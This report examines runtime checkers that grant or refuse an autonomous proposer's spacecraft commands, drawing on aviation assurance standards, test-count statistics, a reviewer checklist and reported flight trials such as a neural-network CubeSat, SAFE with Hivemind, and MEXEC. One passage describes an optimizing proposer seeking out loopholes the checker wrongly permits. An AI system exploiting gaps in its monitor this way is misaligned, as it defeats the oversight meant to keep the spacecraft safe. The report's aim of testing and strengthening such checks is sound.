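To test whether the working implementation matched the kernel in the machine-checked proof, McCann also compared the two on random inputs. An early comparison revealed that they classified a permission differently, which ordinary tests had missed. A later comparison on more than 70,000 inputs found no disagreement.

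### Guidance from aviation

*Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023) gives NASA's preliminary recommendations for runtime checks on civil aircraft. A check should be simpler than the function it watches, do no harm, and be possible to build and verify. It should have at least as much assurance as that function, and enough to match the severity of the worst accident it is meant to prevent.

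Several recommendations apply almost directly to a spacecraft kernel:

- Engineers should include failures of the monitor itself in the safety analysis of the whole vehicle.
- Whatever disables the main function should not disable the monitor or the fallback.
- The fallback should be safe from any state in which the monitor might call on it.
- The conditions assumed during design should match those in operation. ispace's lunar lander failed this test when the company moved its landing site after the design review.

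Brat and Pai acknowledge that the list is incomplete, especially for systems with several levels of monitors and for complicated mode changes that could defeat the monitoring.

The main industry standard is ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021). ASTM wrote it for uncrewed aircraft and still lists it as active. Its architecture surrounds an unassured function with four assured components: an input manager that validates data, a safety monitor, a recovery function, and a switch that selects the output. The standard does not cover hardware and software integration, which is left to other guidance.

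ASTM defines a system's coverage as the conditions in which both the monitor and the recovery function work. Suppose a spacecraft can measure its distance from another satellite reliably only within 200 m, and its retreat manoeuvre works only from 90 m or more. The system then covers distances from 90 to 200 m. A test report that gave only the monitor's range would overstate the protection.

The two documents differ on whether the untrusted function still needs its usual assurance. ASTM offers runtime assurance as an alternative or an addition to traditional design assurance. Brat and Pai say the function still needs its usual assurance, because the whole system has to be safe and a well-tested function provides a second layer of protection. Their position seems better for spacecraft, because if the kernel misses a fixed share of bad proposals, a proposer that makes half as many bad proposals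 will cause half as many false permits.

The separation of components, the independence of the fallback and the idea of coverage all carry over to spacecraft, but the recovery options often don't. ASTM allows a human to act as the recovery function, which is rarely possible when a spacecraft is out of contact. Many aircraft can also land when something goes wrong, an option spacecraft often lack.

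### An assurance case at JPL

An assurance case brings the different kinds of evidence together by dividing a broad claim, such as "the new software will not endanger the spacecraft", into smaller claims until evidence supports each one. Smith, Feather and colleagues (2020), in *Software Assurance of Autonomous Spacecraft Control*, built one at JPL for planning and execution software that a team was adding to a CubeSat already in orbit.

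Building the case drew their attention to interactions between the new software and the old, so they chose a hazard analysis designed for those. The analysis took six meetings of about an hour each with the software engineers, plus preparation between meetings. They confirmed that the existing hazards had protections and identified one protection that needed particular care. They also found hazards that could arise if the team later used more advanced features of the planner.

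The engineers found the structure useful for discussion but did not adopt it for their formal reviews. Smith and colleagues attribute this to JPL's attachment to its established style of review, and the experiment was already unfamiliar to the reviewers. The project had no permit-granting kernel, but a team adding one to existing flight software would face the same problem of interactions, and six hours of meetings is little time to spend on it.

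### Is there a space standard?

Neither NASA's aviation guidance nor the ASTM standard mentions a space standard for permit-granting kernels. One may still exist, so a team should check the publications of CCSDS and the European Cooperation for Space Standardization.

General rules for space software also apply to a kernel. NASA's *HR-39*, a requirement for crewed spacecraft, covers automatic functions whose loss would be catastrophic. The accompanying guidance calls for independent verification, tests of recovery from faults, and complete modified condition/decision coverage of safety-critical code. Under this criterion, tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. If a permit requires a valid signature, enough charge and a camera pointing away from the Sun, four tests are enough. All three conditions hold in one test, and a different single condition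 fails in each of the others. These tests would still pass if the engineers had forgotten a rule about the camera's temperature.

### How to read a test count

Suppose a kernel has made no false permits in n independent trials. If its true false-permit rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5 percent:

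p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If 3,000 trials produce no false permits, the upper bound on the false-permit rate is about 1 in 1,000. Showing that the rate is below 1 in a million would take about 3 million trials without a false permit.

Only bad proposals count as trials, because a harmless proposal cannot lead to a false permit. If 2,700 of the 3,000 proposals were harmless, 300 tested the kernel's ability to refuse, and the upper bound on the share of bad proposals it permits rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. If a proposer submits two bad actions a day, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean a false permit every 500 days on average, and a rate of 1 in 100 would mean one every 50 days.

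The trials must also be independent. Testing 100 slight variations on each of 30 scenarios takes 3,000 runs, but if all the variations on a scenario succeed or fail together, the runs provide only as much evidence as 30 trials, and the bound is close to 1 in 10. If engineers change the kernel after a failure, they should start counting again with new trials.

McCann's 70,000 inputs bound the rate of disagreement between two versions of the kernel at about 1 in 23,000. They don't bound the rate of wrong decisions, because both versions could agree every time and still apply a bad rule.

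The test proposals must also be representative of those in flight. A proposer that seeks out gaps in the rules breaks this condition. Suppose the rules wrongly permit one in 100,000 randomly generated bad proposals. A test with 3,000 such proposals has a 3 percent chance of revealing the gap. But a proposer that searches for actions the kernel will accept may find the gap and use it every day, so the false-permit rate in flight could be thousands of times higher than in the tests.

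A proposer that selects actions to complete as many goals as possible will favour any loophole that makes those goals easier, even without malice. Telling it which rule an action failed, and by how much, helps it correct mistakes but also helps it find loopholes.

A proof that the code enforces its rules covers every proposal, however the proposer chose it, but it doesn't help if the rules themselves have gaps. The best test for such gaps is to have another program search for harmful actions that the kernel would permit, using the same feedback the proposer will have. Any action it finds reveals a gap. Finding none is encouraging, but the 3/n bound on the failure rate doesn't apply.

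### A reviewer's checklist

1. Trace every route from the onboard software and the ground to each thruster, wheel and release device. Mark which routes a proof covers and which only a test covers.
2. Choose several requirements and work out by hand one case just inside each limit and one just outside. Compare the answers with the kernel's verdicts.
3. Delete a condition from a rule and run the tests. If they all still pass, they aren't checking that condition.
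4. List every tool that handles the code between the proof and the flight computer, with its version.
5. Ask for the longest decision time on the flight processor under full load, and check that the dispatcher refuses an action when the verdict is late.
6. Start the fallback from the worst state the kernel allows, with a weak thruster and the largest permitted sensor errors.
7. Make several sensors fail together, especially those that share a power supply or can be blinded by the same light.
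8. Cut the power between the decision, the log entry and the command. Check afterwards that the record is intact and that the spacecraft can't reuse the permit.
9. Ask how many test proposals were bad, how many distinct scenarios they came from, and how many the team ran after the last change to the kernel.
10. Find out who searched for gaps in the rules, how long they spent and what feedback they had.
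11. For each remaining assumption, name the person who accepted it and the events that require a new review, such as a software update, a retrained proposer or a change of destination.

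## What has been tried in flight and on the ground

Few published flight trials include enough detail for a reviewer to complete that checklist. Most reports show that an autonomous function ran on a spacecraft and that the spacecraft survived. They seldom include how many actions a checker refused or what happened next, which matters most for a permit gate. They also differ in who took the measurements, and a company's press release deserves less weight than a paper that shows its data.

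### A neural network steers a CubeSat

In the best-documented trial, a neural network controlled the attitude of a 6U CubeSat, a satellite about the size of a shoebox. Hobbs and colleagues describe it in a 2026 paper on testing spacecraft autonomy. The controller grew out of the STARS programme and had to keep a fixed sensor within 30 degrees of a required direction and at least 45 degrees from the Sun, with as little control effort as possible. The required direction turned as the satellite orbited the Earth, so it sometimes came close to the direction of the Sun. The network chose waypoints, and conventional software turned the satellite.

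Before the flight, the team tested the network under increasingly realistic conditions. They began with thousands of simulations based on textbook equations, including searches for combinations of conditions that would make the network fail, and then used the Basilisk simulator, which modelled the satellite in more detail. In ten tests, the network ran on the spacecraft's processor while a separate computer simulated how the satellite would respond. In another eight, a copy of the satellite's attitude control board processed the commands and drove real reaction wheels.

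These tests closed the loop, meaning that each command changed the simulated attitude, which then became the network's next input. Hobbs and colleagues contrast this with feeding software recorded data, which confirms that the code runs but not that its decisions lead to good results. Tests with recorded data could easily have missed the overly frequent commands that the processor tests revealed, because each command may look reasonable on its own. The hardware tests did not include deliberate faults, such as a failed wheel or sensor.

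In orbit, the network held the required direction while the Sun was far enough away and turned the sensor away as the Sun approached. The sensor stayed at least 45 degrees from the Sun throughout. At about 1,250 seconds, the satellite stopped meeting its 30-degree pointing requirement.

That loss of pointing may have been unavoidable. If the Sun is s degrees from the required direction, the sensor can be at most s + 30 degrees from the Sun without breaking the pointing requirement. The Sun limit requires at least 45 degrees, so no attitude satisfies both requirements when the Sun is within 15 degrees of the required direction. The extra safety buffer in the team's design makes the conflict begin at a larger angle. The network broke the pointing requirement, which was less critical than the Sun limit.

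The flight closely matched ground tests that the team reran afterwards from the satellite's actual starting conditions, which nobody could have known precisely days or weeks ahead. The simulated attitude was usually within 5 degrees of the real one, and the largest differences came while the satellite was settling after big turns. This is good evidence for the model of the satellite's motion, but it doesn't show that the team could have predicted this flight. An error of 5 degrees also matters near a limit, because a simulated closest approach of 48 degrees from the Sun might be 43 degrees in reality.

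Hobbs and colleagues note that early experiments have concentrated on attitude control, which is simpler to learn and safer to test than controlling a spacecraft's path. They cite an earlier flight in which a University of Würzburg network controlled a satellite's attitude at a lower level, through its reaction wheels and magnetic coils. A satellite that points the wrong way can lose power or communication, but there is usually time to correct it. Neither flight is evidence that a neural network can be trusted with thrusters near another satellite.

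### The watchdog's early warning

The team also tested BetterNet, a watchdog that predicts whether the neural network is about to perform badly. Engineers ran simulations and recorded the values inside the network's layers, along with how well the satellite met its two requirements. They then fitted a statistical model that links the internal values to performance. BetterNet uses the current internal values to predict performance and calculate an outlier score, which rises when conditions are unlike those in the simulations.

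On the flight data, the prediction began to fall at about 900 seconds, roughly 350 seconds before the satellite lost its pointing. The outlier score stayed low, which means the conditions resembled the simulations.

Almost six minutes of warning is useful, but one correct warning isn't enough to estimate a false-alarm rate. The outlier score was low, so the flight did not test the alarm for unfamiliar conditions. BetterNet also depends on the internal values of the network it checks, which makes it less independent than a check based on a separate Sun sensor.

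It isn't obvious how a spacecraft should respond to such a warning. Switching to a backup controller at 900 seconds would have given up nearly six minutes during which the network still pointed acceptably, and a backup that only held the required direction could then have broken the Sun limit. The warning would be more useful to a planner, which could schedule another task for that period.

But a planner could get much the same warning from geometry. In a 96-minute orbit, the Sun can move by up to 22 degrees in 350 seconds relative to a direction that turns with the satellite, and this motion is predictable. A fair test would compare BetterNet with a geometric forecast and include failures that geometry can't predict, such as a sticking wheel.

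### Guardrails without authority

On 28 July 2026, the US Air Force Research Laboratory announced a flight in which a neural network controlled a CubeSat's attitude without human intervention (AFRL, 2026). This is almost certainly the flight that Hobbs and colleagues describe. Both accounts feature a CubeSat, a network trained by reinforcement learning, an AI watchdog and runtime assurance guardrails. The Hobbs paper also has a co-author from the laboratory and carries one of its public release numbers. But neither account names the satellite or refers to the other, so the match is unconfirmed.

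According to the press release, the watchdog and guardrails ran in shadow mode. They recorded how they would have responded but did not restrict the untrusted network, which controlled the satellite. This reverses the arrangement in Simplex, where the new controller ran in shadow mode.

In shadow mode, the watchdog and guardrails could not have stopped the network from turning the sensor toward the Sun, although AFRL presents them as part of ensuring the mission's safety. The network stayed within the Sun limit on this flight without their intervention.

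Hobbs and colleagues leave a full analysis of the guardrails to future work, saying it was too extensive for their paper. They do not appear to have published it by early October 2026. The results would be valuable because the Sun came close enough for the network to change course. The team could also use the flight record to find how often the guardrails would have intervened unnecessarily, by comparing each would-be intervention with the sensor's actual angle from the Sun.

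### Sedaro's simulator and the Hivemind flight

A gate that predicts the effects of proposed actions needs an onboard simulator. The American company Sedaro reports that it has run one in orbit, using its Autonomy Framework for the Edge (SAFE) on a NOVI Space satellite. According to Sedaro, the onboard computer completed 150 simulations of the satellite, covering its orbit, surroundings, control system, flight software and power. The simulator ran more than 200 times faster than real time.

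At that speed, a 96-minute orbit takes about 29 seconds to simulate and a 70-second close approach about a third of a second, which is fast enough for many of the checks a kernel would make. The press release doesn't show that the predictions were accurate, because it doesn't compare them with the battery charge or attitude that the satellite later measured. It also doesn't mention any command that was stopped because of a prediction.

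SAFE later flew with Hivemind, autonomy software that Shield AI had previously used on aircraft. Hivemind proposed commands and SAFE approved them, the separation of roles that a permit gate needs. Together they managed one real satellite and five virtual ones, balancing imaging requests against battery charge, pointing and spacecraft health. Shield AI (2026) reports that the real satellite executed 189 approved commands in 24 hours, or about one every eight minutes.

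The announcement does not give the number of commands SAFE refused, and a checker that approved everything could also have produced 189 approvals. The flight would be strong evidence for a gate if Hivemind had proposed 200 commands and SAFE had blocked 11 that would have drained the battery. If Hivemind proposed only those 189, the flight mainly shows that the two programs can work together. Even if all 189 were harmless and independent, the 95 percent upper bound on the share of approved commands that are harmful would be about 1.6 percent.

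It is also unclear how much of the checking people did. According to the announcement, NOVI's operators contributed verification and validation, and Sedaro's chief executive describes the simulators as a way for operators to validate decisions before execution. If a person reviewed every command, the trial tested a tool for operators more than an onboard gate.

Shield AI says that in a second experiment, SAFE and the simulators increased the satellite's rate of starting contacts through the Iridium communications network by 8 percentage points. The announcement gives no baseline, so the rate could have risen from 10 to 18 percent or from 90 to 98 percent.

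All these figures come from companies promoting their own products. Sedaro says it plans to make SAFE open source, which would let other engineers examine how it approves a command. They would still need the flight's proposals, refusals and measurements to judge how well SAFE worked.

### JPL's executive on ASTERIA

JPL's MEXEC is a better-documented example of a checker that has flown with authority over commands. Troesch, Mirza and colleagues (2020), in *MEXEC*, report that the software ran on ASTERIA, a small space telescope, from 4 to 20 September 2019. MEXEC is the added planning software that JPL's assurance case covered.

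MEXEC's planner schedules tasks, and its executive checks the conditions for each task before sending the command. If the conditions don't hold within a set time, the task fails and the executive doesn't send the command. The executive can also check conditions while a task runs. ASTERIA used MEXEC to observe a star, New York City, the Moon and the asteroid Vesta. Every uploaded task network ran as expected, apart from occasional one-second delays caused by an imprecise clock.

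The executive could therefore stop real commands, but the flight did little to test this ability. The team wanted to show that MEXEC could reproduce ASTERIA's usual operations, so they converted operator-written command sequences into tasks. The executive enforced only the task order and a rule that no other sequence could be running. It did not check the battery or the angle to the Sun, and no untrusted software proposed actions.

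Memory limits weakened the check further. MEXEC had only 2 MB, enough for about 100 tasks, while an ASTERIA sequence could contain thousands of commands, so the team let a single task start a whole stored sequence. MEXEC checked whether the sequence could begin, and ASTERIA's ordinary software then issued the individual commands. A permit gate built this way would also need to check the contents of each sequence.

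The team also found that ASTERIA reported a sequence as complete when the sequence had only started. In testbed runs, this sometimes caused the next task to begin too early, so before the flight the team added the rule about other sequences. A kernel has the same problem if it accepts a completion signal as evidence that an action has finished.

Troesch and colleagues planned a second flight experiment to test how MEXEC responded to problems. The ASTERIA satellite stopped communicating before they could run it, so they used a ground testbed instead. The experiment concerned the momentum that builds up in reaction wheels as they counter outside torques. Too much momentum triggered ASTERIA's fault protection, which put the satellite into safe mode and reset it. The operators then lost the upcoming observations and had to use the next radio contacts for recovery.

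MEXEC used a lower momentum threshold than fault protection so that it would act first. When momentum exceeded this threshold, the executive commanded the satellite to shed momentum, and the planner removed observations from the schedule until momentum had dropped to a safe level. Radio contacts could still go ahead unless fault protection had triggered.

During the test, the momentum passed the threshold four times. MEXEC recovered each time, and the testbed never entered safe mode. All four breaches happened between observations, so the test did not show what would happen if MEXEC had to interrupt an observation. The team had also chosen thresholds to suit the simulator's behaviour.

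Onboard planners flew long before MEXEC. NASA's Remote Agent flew on Deep Space One for 48 hours, and the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment ran on the Earth Observing One satellite for more than 12 years. MEXEC's executive is not an independent check on its planner, because both rely on the same description of each task. An error in that description would affect both the plan and the check.

### ASTRA, from advice to control

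NASA's Stennis Space Center developed ASTRA, an autonomy system with its own processor, and flew it on LizzieSat-1, a 100 kg satellite operated by Sidus Space that launched in March 2024. Before launch, NASA said the Stennis team would at some point command the satellite's flight computer and carry out mission objectives autonomously.

*ASTRA* (Underwood, Figueroa and colleagues, 2025) describes two modes of operation. In monitoring mode, ASTRA reads telemetry and can make recommendations, but it doesn't command the satellite. In vehicle-commanding mode, it can send commands, but only after Sidus's mission operations director has given permission. This permission is for entering the mode, which is much broader than approving a single action.

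The paper reports monitoring in orbit but does not report any use of vehicle-commanding mode, which was a secondary objective. NASA announced that the team had completed the primary objectives, which were to activate ASTRA, confirm this with a message to the ground, and update its software remotely. Underwood and colleagues state that the flight validated ASTRA's autonomy capability, which seems generous given that ASTRA had not controlled the satellite.

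The next version was tested on an engineering unit on the ground. It forecasts the battery's charge and selects the least important equipment to switch off if the charge would fall below a limit set for the mission. The eclipse check for DEMOSAT-1 similarly tests a forecast against a constraint. The design also records each command with its time and reason, which a flight reviewer would want. The paper does not report how accurate the forecasts were.

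Software assurance staff classified the first version as not safety-critical and planned to reassess later ones. A reassessment is certainly needed before ASTRA gets control of the power system, because a mistaken command to turn off a radio may cut off contact, whereas a recommendation can be ignored.

### Trials still to fly

OPS-SAT VOLT, an upcoming European Space Agency mission led by the British company Craft Prospect, is to have an onboard autonomy supervisor that checks an AI planner's proposed solution in real time. The satellite will carry experiments in optical communication, quantum key distribution and hyperspectral imaging, which must share its time and resources. Craft Prospect and GMV are developing the planner, which uses reinforcement learning, and a separate neural network that detects anomalies in telemetry.

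The companies intend the supervisor to be verifiable but have not yet shown that it is. Its value as a gate will depend on whether it can block a plan and what evidence it uses. For example, if it accepts the anomaly detector's output without checking it, an unverified neural network becomes part of the trusted computing base.

AstroForge, an American asteroid-mining company, plans to test its autonomy software, Solo, first in shadow mode on the DeepSpace-2 spacecraft and then in control of Autonomy-1 in early 2027. Wall (2026), in *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027*, quotes these plans from the company's post of 22 September 2026. *We Built the Spacecraft*, an earlier statement by Gialich, reports that AstroForge had assembled DeepSpace-2 and planned to launch it in the fourth quarter of 2026, but it doesn't mention Solo. DeepSpace-2,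 which weighs about 200 kg, is to meet and photograph a near-Earth asteroid.

Solo will sit above conventional flight software. Gialich writes in *Flight Software at AstroForge* that this software succeeds if it keeps the spacecraft within its thermal and power limits, handles hardware failures and gives operators clear information. It could include a gate, but keeping a spacecraft within limits is different from checking each of Solo's commands before execution.

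AstroForge claims that Autonomy-1 will complete its whole mission after separation from the rocket without a command from the ground. A kernel on such a spacecraft could not defer an irreversible action to the operators. They would have to load all the mission intent before launch and could not correct mistakes in it after separation.

### What shadow mode can show

Shadow mode is good for testing whether software runs on a flight processor, meets its deadlines and handles real sensor data. Its other benefits depend on whether the checker or the proposer is running in shadow mode.

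False refusals are in one respect easier to study when the checker runs in shadow mode, because the spacecraft still carries out the actions the checker would have refused, and the team can see whether they did any harm. With a checker that can block actions, the team can't observe what a refused action would have done.

Suppose DEMOSAT-1's kernel runs in shadow mode for 30 days while the satellite performs 200 actions a day. The kernel would have refused 30 of the 6,000 actions, and the telemetry shows that 27 of those 30 were harmless. If all 27 were false refusals, the rate is 0.9 a day. With a 12-hour wait after each, the mission would lose 31 percent of its time, so the operators would know to change the response or improve the measurements before giving the kernel authority.

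However, some of the 27 refusals may have been correct. If the worst-case angle to the Sun was 44.8 degrees, the kernel was right to refuse even though the actual angle turned out to be 47 degrees. The team should separate refusals caused by uncertain data from those caused by a bad rule, because a better sensor would fix only the first kind.

False permits are harder to find in shadow mode. The checker can wrongly permit an action only when the proposer suggests a dangerous one, and a team that expected this would not leave the proposer in control. The data also become less relevant after the first disagreement, because the spacecraft carries out the proposer's action, whereas a working gate would have refused it and started a fallback. Later verdicts may concern situations that the gate would have prevented.

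When the proposer runs in shadow mode, as AstroForge plans for Solo, another controller determines what happens next, so the proposer's errors can't build up over successive commands. Such a test might not have revealed the CubeSat network's tendency to command too often. The team can compare the proposals with what the operators did, but a difference doesn't show which choice was better.

A gate must have authority to block commands before a team can test whether a refusal keeps a command from the hardware, whether the fallback takes over in time and whether the spacecraft resumes work afterwards. Another advantage of active guardrails, according to Hobbs and colleagues, is that a team can test autonomy near its limits, where the most useful data are. An active guardrail corrects a dangerous action so the test can continue, a protection that a guardrail in shadow mode can't provide.

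The clearest evidence so far of checkers overruling a proposer comes from the ground, including the ASTROS laser test and the simulated lunar rover that used AKR. Glass Box and the runtime shield with a recovery deadline have also been tested only in simulation.

A team could gather some of the missing flight evidence at little risk by giving the gate authority over one reversible task and temporarily making a limit stricter than necessary. For example, DEMOSAT-1's operators could raise the minimum angle between the camera and the Sun from 45 to 60 degrees, then request a photograph at 50 degrees. The kernel should reject the request, the camera should not take the picture, and the planned fallback should begin. If the gate failed, the camera would still be 5 degrees clear of the real limit. This would test the whole path from rejection to recovery on the actual spacecraft, though it wouldn't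 reveal a missing rule.

### The trials compared

In the last column, "none" means the published account describes no signed mission intent. "Partial" beliefs means the system used measured or predicted spacecraft data, but its account gives no age limits or error bounds for accepting that data.

| Trial | Proposer | Checker | Could the checker stop an action? | What the team measured | Who reported it | Signed intent / beliefs / constraints |
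|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CubeSat attitude control, 2026 | Neural network | BetterNet and guardrails | No, they ran in shadow mode | Sun limit kept; warning 350 seconds before loss of pointing; no guardrail results | Hobbs and colleagues in a technical paper; AFRL in a press release | None / partial / yes |
| Sedaro's onboard simulations | No separate proposer reported | SAFE | Not shown | 150 simulations, at over 200 times real time | Sedaro, a company claim | None / partial / not specified |
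| Hivemind flight, 2026 | Hivemind | SAFE, with an unclear role for operators | Implied, but no refusals reported | 189 approved commands executed in 24 hours | Shield AI, a company claim | None / partial / not specified |
| MEXEC on ASTERIA, 2019 | Operators' sequences, scheduled by MEXEC | MEXEC's executive | Yes | All task networks ran, with small timing errors | Troesch and colleagues, in a technical paper | None / partial / task order only |
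| MEXEC on the ground testbed | MEXEC's planner, using tasks from the ground | MEXEC's executive | Yes | Four momentum breaches and four recoveries | Troesch and colleagues, in a technical paper | None / partial / yes |
| ASTRA on LizzieSat-1 | ASTRA, in monitoring mode | Sidus's mission operations director | Yes, by withholding permission to command | Activation and a remote software update | Underwood and colleagues, in a technical paper | None / partial / battery limit tested only on the ground |
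| OPS-SAT VOLT, planned | Reinforcement-learning planner | Autonomy supervisor | Not specified | No flight results yet | The developers, as a plan | None / not specified / not specified |
| Solo, planned | Solo | Conventional flight software may limit its actions | Not needed in shadow mode; not specified for Autonomy-1 | No flight results yet | AstroForge, quoted by Wall | None / not specified / thermal and power limits in the flight software |
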